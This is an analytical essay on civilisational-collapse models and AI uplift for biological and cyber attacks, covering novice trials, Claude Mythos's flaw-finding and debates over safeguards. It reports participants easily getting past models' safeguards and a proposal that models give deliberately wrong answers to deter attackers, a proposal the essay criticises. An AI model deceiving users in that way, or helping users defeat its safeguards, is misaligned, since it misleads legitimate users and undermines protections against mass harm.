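People differ in how likely they are to attack. Sotos claimed that this variation makes survival less likely than if everyone had the average *P*. This is correct if each actor has a fixed chance and some chances are higher than others. But if everyone has the same unknown *P*, the uncertainty makes survival more likely than if *P* were known to equal its average.

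Take two actors with an average yearly chance of 50%, an absurdly high figure that makes the difference easy to see.

| Situation | Chance of surviving one year |
|---|---|
| Both actors have a 50% chance | 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% |
| One has a 10% chance and the other 90% | 0.9 × 0.1 = 9% |
| Both have 10% or both have 90%, and each case is equally likely | (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) ÷ 2 = 41% |

The last row combines the dangers. Civilisation will almost certainly fall if both actors are dangerous, but it has a good chance of surviving if both are fairly safe.

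Sotos showed in 2021 that the median survival time depends only on the sum of everyone's yearly chances of causing a collapse (*P*), unless someone's *P* is above about 10%. Someone three times as dangerous as the others therefore counts as three people. One exceptional person can still dominate the total. If one of Sotos's 2,755 rich people and families had a *P* of 15%, the median would drop from 251 years to 4.2.

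Shared uncertainty has a large effect even when *P* is small. Suppose *E* is 180,000 and *P* is either one in ten million or one in a billion for everyone, with equal probability. The average *P* is about one in 20 million.

| What is known about *P* | Chance of surviving 100 years | Chance of surviving 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| It equals the average | 40% | 0.01% |
| It is one of the two values, but nobody knows which | 57% | 42% |

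The first-year risk is almost the same in both rows, so this is no reason to relax now. Over many centuries, however, the average becomes very misleading. If *P* is really one in a billion, civilisation will probably last 1,000 years, but averaging in the higher value hides that possibility.

Much of the real uncertainty is shared in this way. Whether a civilisation-ending germ is possible depends on biology, so the answer is the same for all 180,000 people. This also helps explain why Bostrom expected so little from halving the number of willing attackers. If *P* is high, half as many attackers are still far too many, and if *P* is low, civilisation was already fairly safe. In the example with two possible values of *P*, halving *E* raises the chance of surviving 1,000 years only from 42% to 46%, cutting the risk by about 7%.

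The same distinction applies to a list of different threats. *Universal Doomsday* (2013) assumes no knowledge of what fraction of civilisations survive each threat, so it treats every fraction from zero to one as equally likely. If ten threats each have their own unknown fraction, the average chance of surviving all ten is one half to the tenth power, or about 0.1%. That chance rises to one in 11, or about 9%, if the same unknown fraction applies to all ten.

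### Why Sotos doubts that defence will catch up

Better defences would lower *E* or *P*, but Sotos expects attackers to stay ahead, because germs can spread widely before anyone develops and distributes a countermeasure, and because a vaccine has to be safe while a weapon does not. Like Persson and Savulescu, he points out that a body is easier to damage than to repair and that an attacker can choose the weapon. He adds that doctors are looking for ways around the immune system so that it will not destroy the viruses they use in gene therapy.

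He thinks the quick success of the Covid-19 vaccines has made people too confident. The pandemic would have been much worse if the virus had spread through water, as cholera does, or had been as hard to vaccinate against as HIV. These are fair warnings about relying on vaccines, but they apply less to masks and clean indoor air.

Sotos may still be right about the balance. But his reasons are technical ones about how germs spread, how vaccines work and what doctors know, so someone applying the formula to a different technology would have to make a new case.

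### The silence of the sky

Sotos also used his model to suggest an answer to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why astronomers have found no alien civilisations if intelligent life is common. Astronomers often discuss the paradox using the Drake equation, which estimates how many detectable civilisations the galaxy contains. The equation multiplies the rate at which stars form by the fractions that lead to planets, life, intelligence and technology, and then by *L*, the average number of years a civilisation remains detectable.

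In Sotos's model, *L* is less than 1 ÷ (*E* × *P*). With 180,000 actors and a *P* of one in ten million, that is about 56 years. *A probabilistic analysis of the Fermi paradox* (2020) calculates that the galaxy can contain at most about 0.1 × *L* technological civilisations at a time. Together, the two results allow no more than about six. If *P* were one in a billion, the limit would be about 560. (A civilisation might broadcast for a long time before anyone in it learned to engineer germs, which would add to these figures.)

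Sotos also links biotechnology to the "Great Filter", Robin Hanson's name for whatever stops lifeless matter from developing into civilisations that spread through space. In his model, half of a group of civilisations would survive for one median lifetime, a quarter for two, and so on. After 80 median lifetimes, about one in 10²⁴ would be left. If the median were 100 years, this would take 8,000 years, which is very short compared with the age of the galaxy.

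The calculation assumes that every civilisation develops advanced biotechnology before it starts to colonise other stars, and that all of them face similar odds. It is very sensitive to exceptions. If one civilisation in 100 found a lasting defence, 1% would survive 80 median lifetimes, instead of one in 10²⁴. To be a filter, biotechnology would have to stop nearly every civilisation, and Sotos's model can't show that none would find such a defence.

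Our failure to detect other technological civilisations is weak evidence that they are short-lived. Rahvar and Rouhani (2026), in *Constraints on the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilizations in the Galaxy*, assume that the galaxy has a million Earth-like planets, that each supports life for about five billion years and that every one eventually produces a technological civilisation. If only one civilisation exists at a time, the typical lifetime can be no more than about 5,000 years. But if only one such planet in 1,000 ever produced a civilisation, the limit would rise to five million years. Rahvar and Rouhani stress that they are setting an upper limit under optimistic assumptions, not predicting how long civilisations last. Civilisations that lived for between 5,000 and 100,000 years could also exist at the same time without detecting one another.

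Even if something does cut civilisations short, we can't identify it from the silence, because different causes would leave the sky equally quiet. *Fermi's Paradox* (2009) lists bioterrorism, nuclear war and the misuse of nanotechnology among the possible forms of self-destruction. *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (2024) makes a similar argument about AI and arrives at an *L* of 100 to 200 years. Dougan (2026), in *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, proposes a filter that involves no weapon, in which intelligent species have too few children and slowly die out.

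Other researchers question whether *L* is short. *The Drake Equation at 60* (2021) argues that self-destruction may be extremely rare, and that nobody can determine *L* without meeting aliens and asking them. It reports that some early supporters of the search for alien signals thought as many as 99% of civilisations would destroy themselves before making contact. *The Case for Technosignatures* (2022) warns against treating humanity as typical and argues that technology could outlast the biological life that produced it.

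Sotos's model measures a civilisation's lifespan only up to its first collapse, but survivors might rebuild. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026) therefore treats a civilisation's life as a series of active and inactive phases. Even two very long-lived civilisations could seldom be detectable at the same time.

Some later work has kept the general idea of Sotos's model but dropped the count of people. *A Statistical Estimation of the Occurrence of Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2020) cites him to support the possibility that intelligent life destroys itself, then assigns a fixed probability of this happening in every million years. The researchers acknowledge that this ignores changes over time and differences between societies. Without *E*, the model can't be used to examine who could cause the disaster or what would stop them.

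### Superintelligence as one more actor

In his 2021 paper, Sotos applied the formula to superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. He argued that intelligence is dangerous only when it controls something that can do harm. Joseph Stalin was able to have a million people killed in 1937 and 1938 because he controlled the Soviet security forces. He could not have done it in Switzerland, even with the same intelligence. A new superintelligence would likewise depend at first on weapons and laboratories that people had already built, so Sotos counts it as one more actor.

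If 3,000 biologists each have a one-in-a-million yearly chance of ending civilisation, the median survival time is 231 years. Adding a superintelligence with the same chance shortens it by 28 days. With 30,000 biologists, adding the superintelligence shortens the median by less than seven hours.

These tiny figures depend on giving the machine the same *P* as a biologist. Sotos also considers a superintelligence with a 5% yearly chance of ending civilisation, equivalent to adding 50,000 biologists. He thinks the world will probably have that many dangerous biologists before it has a murderous machine. But if there were still only 3,000, such a machine would cut the median from 231 years to about 13. His claim that superintelligence is unimportant therefore depends on the weakest part of the model, his high estimate of how many people can already end civilisation.

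Counting the machine as one actor also leaves out any help it gives to others. Sotos does worry about such help from simpler software he calls "savants", programs that far exceed people in one or a few fields, such as predicting how proteins fold. Even without goals of its own, a savant that let 100,000 more people design a deadly germ would add 100,000 to *E*.

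## Artificial intelligence: general warnings and measured effects

Sotos could only guess how many people might be able to design a deadly germ with the help of software. Researchers now measure such help by comparing the performance of a group given an AI model with that of a group given only the internet. They call the difference uplift. Their results are relevant to *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic.

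### Ability without discipline

Amodei pictures advanced AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", with millions of copies of a model that outperforms Nobel Prize winners in most fields and can work alone for weeks. When he discusses misuse, he assumes that these models obey their users and that anyone can use one, including people who want to kill.

Causing mass death takes motive and ability, and Amodei thinks few people have had both. Someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a good career and a disciplined character, and so a lot to lose. A disturbed loner may want to kill strangers but would never finish the training. Amodei fears that AI will remove this protection by guiding an ordinary person through the work over weeks or months, much as a support line helps a customer fix a computer.

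If he is right, the danger grows faster than Ord's pool of capable people, because the newcomers would be more willing to kill than the specialists. Suppose that 30,000 specialists could release a deadly germ and one in ten million of them would do it, for an expected 0.003 attackers. AI then gives the same ability to three million other people, of whom one in a million would use it, which adds three expected attackers. In this invented example, the number of capable people grows about 100-fold and the expected number of attackers about 1,000-fold.

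Amodei says the best objection to his argument is that people who could use AI in this way may not want to. A germ might infect the attacker, is hard to aim at chosen victims, and does not suit the military fantasies of many killers. The work would take months even with help, and most disturbed people may lack the patience. Amodei calls this "very flimsy protection", because ideological terrorists can be patient and one attacker would be enough. Both points are fair, but he expects AI to make discipline unnecessary, and that discipline includes patience. An AI model that explains each step doesn't make its user patient.

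Amodei presents his argument as an explanation of Bill Joy's essay, but the two arguments differ. The passage he quotes is about rare materials and large facilities, and the idea that skilled people are less likely to want mass murder is Amodei's own. His quotation also omits the sentence in which Joy claims that knowledge alone will be enough. Amodei disagrees with that claim, pointing out that anyone can download a genome but much of the practical know-how is hard to find. He proposes that AI will supply this know-how. He also rejects Joy's remedy of giving up the research, and proposes laws, safeguards on AI models and better defences against disease.

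Elsewhere in the essay, Amodei criticises people who are certain that AI will seize power, because they mistake "a vague conceptual argument" for proof. His own warning about misuse is also general, though he claims much less certainty for it. He has good reasons not to explain how anyone would make a biological weapon, but the omission means readers can't judge from the essay which obstacles AI would remove.

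### The catastrophic tools argument

AI Impacts sets out a broader version of the warning, which it calls the argument from catastrophic tools:

1. Some technologies other than AI would endanger humanity if people developed them.
2. AI will greatly speed up the development of these technologies.
3. AI will give many more people access to them.
4. Therefore AI endangers humanity.

This is an indirect form of the general argument, because AI does its damage through other technologies. It is only as strong as the case that each of those technologies can be used for mass destruction. If Smalley was right that molecular manufacturing is impossible, for instance, no amount of intelligence will produce a nanofactory.

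Speed matters more for weapons that are possible but difficult. Amodei's example is mirror bacteria. In 2024, scientists thought people could plausibly create them within one to a few decades. He suggests that an AI far more capable than those of early 2026 might find a way much sooner. AI Impacts includes the usual reply that AI would also speed up work to reduce such risks. This is true of designing a vaccine, but less true of persuading governments to pay for it or people to take it.

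Access is easier to test than speed, because researchers can watch what people achieve with existing AI models. AI Impacts quotes a 2024 assessment by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which found no clear evidence that AI helped people obtain dangerous germs more than the internet did, and larger trials followed.

### Novices with and without AI

Three studies show how much AI's measured effect depends on the task. The research organisation Active Site ran the largest laboratory trial (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). Researchers at the company Scale AI and elsewhere set problems that people could solve at a computer (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*). A small pilot took place at Los Alamos National Laboratory (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues,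 2025, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*).

| Study | Novices | Task | Success with AI | Success with internet only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 | Three core laboratory tasks, over eight weeks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 | Eight sets of biology problems on a computer | About 17% correct | About 5% correct |
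| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 10 | One three-day laboratory procedure, first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

The volunteers in the Active Site trial were mostly undergraduates with almost no laboratory experience. They worked four hours a day in a well-equipped laboratory, on tasks that together resembled building a virus from its genetic code. Nobody taught them the techniques, and they had to work out which supplies to request. The AI group could use the best mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

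The P-value for the core tasks was 0.759, which means that if AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to the AI group about three times in four. But the AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks and was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Its clearest advantage was in growing human cells, where 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group. Even that difference narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance.

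Hong and colleagues later pooled all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 times, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62 times. Amodei had written that by mid-2025 Anthropic's measurements suggested AI might be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success "in several relevant areas". For laboratory tasks like these, the trial's results are consistent with a doubling but make a tripling unlikely.

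The trial had too few participants for tasks this hard. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group to complete the core tasks, but only one in 15 did. With so few successes, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It is therefore good evidence against a dramatic effect but weak evidence against a moderate one.

Some details support the view that tacit knowledge was a barrier. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like or how to keep a sample clean. Over the weeks, AI users came to find AI less helpful, while people without it grew more convinced that it would have helped them. Patience also mattered. Although the volunteers were paid by the hour, 25 of the 153 dropped out or missed too many sessions.

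AI helped far more with tasks done on a computer. Participants in Zhang and colleagues' study spent up to 13 hours on a task, and those with AI did better on seven of the eight sets of problems. Zhang and colleagues describe them as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure seems to be an odds ratio, since accuracy rose from about 5% to 17%, a little over threefold. The exception was a virus-design problem for which everyone received the key scientific paper. The internet group scored 58% on it and the AI group 53%, which suggests that much of AI's benefit on the other problems came from finding the right information.

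Novices with AI also beat experts without it on three of the four sets of problems where the researchers could compare them. This doesn't show that the novices had expert skill, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question and the AI models often scored higher alone than the novices using them. On one molecular biology test, the best model scored 49% alone, while novices with AI scored 25%.

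The Los Alamos pilot was too small to show whether AI helped. If AI made no difference, chance would still give the AI group a lead at least as large as three successes to one about a quarter of the time. Specialists also helped participants who got stuck. After a second attempt, four of the five people with AI had succeeded. The paper reports three of five for the internet group, but its description of the attempts implies two. The pilot was more useful for showing how AI fails. An early version of the setup used a model that could see and speak, and it repeatedly told people to press a red button on machines that didn't have one.

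### Bad advice, newer models and experts

In November 2026, researchers at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and at RAND published a new analysis of the Active Site trial, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026). It examined a task in which participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA on a computer and then join them in the laboratory. According to the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group had chosen correctly but only 12 had finished the task, so the difficulty seemed to be the laboratory work.

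Notebooks and chat records showed that many participants had requested both right and wrong pieces of DNA, then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used the right pieces and a suitable method, and 12 of them succeeded. That is 41%, about twice the 21% that the original count implied. The AI models had often given bad advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer made several of the important mistakes. The newer models also gave better answers to badly written questions.

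This makes the trial less reassuring, because a company can correct bad advice in its next model, while a lack of manual skill would take much longer to overcome. But this finding doesn't show that novices with 2026 models would succeed. Most of the 29 who had made the right choices still failed, and this was only one of the three core tasks.

Other evidence from the second half of 2026 is more about the models than their users. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that many standard tests are no longer very informative, and that recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks thought to matter for real risks. A September review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), concluded that the evidence on laboratory work was mixed, with AI helping more on digital tasks than on physical ones. According to Turner (2026),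 *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, OpenAI's latest safety report includes a test of how much of a simulated laboratory workflow its model GPT-6.2 Astra can carry out alone. Success in a simulation would not show whether a novice could do the same work by hand.

Novices are easy to recruit, but they may also be the wrong people to study, because a specialist needs less help to cause mass death. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* points out that AI agents can increasingly run biological design software by themselves, which gives more people access to it and lets experts test many more designs. In a written exercise that Anthropic ran for Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with doctorates scored much higher with AI than with the internet alone, though none of their plans was fully workable.

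In September 2026 Anthropic published five cases of scientists using its chatbot, Claude, for worrying biological research. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, notes that the company blocked the chats although no law required it to.

The danger may not rise in proportion to uplift. The Forecasting Research Institute asked forecasters to suppose that a repeat of the Active Site trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. Given that result, they expected a human-caused outbreak to be only twice as likely. This is consistent with an attack requiring many steps, some of which take more than laboratory skill.

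### A model that found software flaws

Attacking a computer doesn't require a laboratory, so software is a more direct test of whether general ability brings offensive ability. In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and limited access to it because of its skill at finding security flaws. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic debuts Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company said it had not originally trained the model for security work. Even so, Anthropic said Mythos had found flaws in every major operating system and web browser.

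Outside tests supported much of this. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the model improved on its predecessors, especially in simulated multi-stage attacks. By May, third-party testing suggested that OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber was as good as Mythos Preview at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026).

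These results support the general argument's claim that the same power serves good and bad ends. A model that can repair a flaw in a program can usually also work out how to exploit it. In biology, the link between a model's ability and what its user can do is much weaker, because the user may spoil the sample even when the model's explanation of the experiment is completely correct.

The ability also arrived quickly. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of 157 people between September 2025 and January 2026, using earlier models. Nearly all failed the harder challenges with or without AI, and most differences were not statistically significant. On the easiest challenge, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and by five for people with technical backgrounds. Within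 months, the next model exceeded what these results would have suggested.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that AI's cyber abilities were doubling every eight months, and by February it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that Mythos and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend. AISI could not yet tell whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

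### Giving defenders a head start

Anthropic gave Mythos first to organisations that maintain important software, in a programme called *Project Glasswing* (2026). It hoped they would find and repair flaws before attackers obtained a similar model. By June about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations, according to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). In October Anthropic moved to three access levels, and security professionals apply for the one that suits their work.

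Sceptics thought Anthropic had exaggerated. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the existing trend. The practical gain in finding flaws was much less clear. Glasswing's partners had reported many flaws, but they had also spent much more money looking for them. The count of 10,000 therefore doesn't show how many they would have found with an older model and the same budget.

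Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reported that early fears of a wave of hacking looked overstated after a month. Early users also told Axios that people still had to direct the model and check its findings. These reports are somewhat reassuring, but a month of restricted access is little evidence of what would happen if everyone had the model.

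A head start helps defenders only if they repair the flaws before it ends. If GPT-5.5-Cyber matched Mythos, Anthropic's lead over OpenAI lasted only weeks, although attackers did not necessarily have access to OpenAI's model. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) interprets a warning from the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, as an admission that nobody can keep such abilities from malicious people any longer. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so its maker can't withdraw access.

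None of this amounts to mass destruction. Amodei himself worries less about cyberattacks than about biological attacks, because cyberattacks are much less likely to kill people on a large scale and defenders have a better chance of keeping up with them. Mythos is an example of general ability bringing offensive ability, but it would take a separate argument to show that hackers could use that offensive ability to kill millions.

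Weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret, may give defenders less time to respond than ordinary software flaws. On 5 December 2026 the two companies published their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. They had found weaknesses and reported them to the US government, but said these posed no immediate threat to the public. They had also restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. A weakness in a widely used method of encryption, unlike a flaw in one program, could affect thousands of products, whose makers would all have to replace the method. Secrecy can give them more time to do this, but as with Bostrom's imaginary bomb, it can't stop other people from making the same discovery.

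### Do the defences belong in the model?

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that developers can make a model safe by controlling what it will do. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares trying to build a model that nobody can misuse to trying to build a computer that nobody can use for harm. They argue that whether a request is harmful usually depends on facts the model doesn't have. For example, a person who asks for a persuasive email to a company's staff may be a marketing manager or a thief after their passwords. A model that grants every such request will sometimes help thieves, but refusing them all would make it useless.

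Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore put the main defences elsewhere. Email filters can catch fraudulent messages whether a person or an AI wrote them, and software companies can use AI to find their own flaws first. In their view, AI is like electricity or the internet, which spread slowly enough for institutions to adapt. They would rather make society more resilient than try to keep AI in a few hands, because such restrictions would fail as soon as one capable model escaped control.

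Some of the trial evidence supports them. In Zhang and colleagues' study, about 90% of participants with AI reported no difficulty getting past the models' safeguards to obtain sensitive biological information. The spread of open-weight models is also a reason not to rely on any one company's restrictions. Glasswing is partly in line with their advice, since its purpose was to strengthen other people's software.

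Amodei answers that downstream defences are much weaker in biology. Like Sotos, he expects a germ to do much of its damage before people can respond, so he considers prevention the main line of defence. Existing institutions don't always provide it. Amodei cites a study in which 36 of 38 companies that make DNA to order supplied material containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus. He wants the law to require such companies to screen orders, as a supplement to safeguards on AI models.

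Safeguards can also be stronger than the ones Zhang and colleagues' participants met. Since mid-2025 Anthropic has used a classifier, a separate program that checks a model's output and blocks material related to biological weapons. Amodei says it has held up well against sophisticated attempts to get round it. Weaker safeguards can still slow people down. In Aguirre and colleagues' trial, half of the participants with AI met refusals, and 40% of those who did had to ask again at least three times.

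A model can't tell from a question whether a stranger is a security engineer or a criminal, but a company can partly solve this problem by checking who its customers are before giving them its most capable system. Anthropic's access levels are meant to work this way. They would fail against a criminal with a respectable job, like the specialist who the FBI believed had mailed the anthrax letters.

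Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest where people can repair the damage and improve their defences after an attack. A bank, for example, can refund a stolen payment and change its filters. People can't rely on such trial and error with a pandemic, so safeguards on the model make sense even if determined people sometimes get past them.

### Acting before the measurements are in

In an essay for the AI testing organisation METR (2026), a researcher on the Active Site trial distinguishes a developer's decision about when to start building a safeguard from its decision about when the safeguard must work reliably. Building one takes months, so a company that starts only after a trial has found serious uplift will be too late. He recommends building safeguards in advance and testing them in ordinary use, which also gives engineers time to make the model refuse fewer harmless scientific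 questions.

Trials are slow compared with AI development. The Active Site study took a team of four more than a year, and AI companies released four leading models while it was running. The results appeared six months after the last session. If AI cyber abilities double every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February 2026, they grow about 2.4-fold in six months. No one has measured such a rate for help with laboratory work, but the bad advice that held back participants in 2025 had largely disappeared from 2026 models.

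Anthropic introduced its classifier when its own tests suggested that its models were approaching a dangerous level. The Active Site trial, held that summer with some of the same models, then found no significant uplift on the core tasks, so the company may have acted before it had to. For some models the classifier accounted for nearly 5% of the cost of answering users, which is a real expense but a small one compared with even a slight chance of a pandemic. Competition could still lead companies to drop such protection, since a rival without it can charge less.

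Zhang and colleagues would require developers and governments to show that a model does not make dangerous biology easier, or else to add much stronger safeguards. This is reasonable for a specific danger, such as help with making a virus, which researchers can define and test. It would be unworkable for misuse in general, because nobody can prove that a capable model has no harmful use. Zhang and colleagues also suggest that plausible but wrong answers may deter attackers better than refusals. The failures in the Active Site trial show how well bad advice can derail a novice, but a model that deliberately misled people would also mislead doctors and students.

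Amodei recommends legislating gradually, first requiring companies to disclose what they know about the risks, then adding stricter rules once there is stronger evidence of a specific danger. He thinks rules made too early often backfire, though by January 2026 he believed the time for a law on biological weapons might be close. This order makes sense for measures that are expensive or hard to reverse. Cheap measures, such as screening DNA orders, need less evidence because they would also protect people from attackers who never use AI.

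How long a developer can wait between trials also depends on whether it can tighten its safeguards later. If it can, and misuse is unlikely, METR's author thinks a slightly higher risk may be tolerable for a few months between trials. A company that publishes a model's weights gives up that option, because other people can keep their copies and remove the safeguards. It would need to determine before release whether the risk is tolerable.
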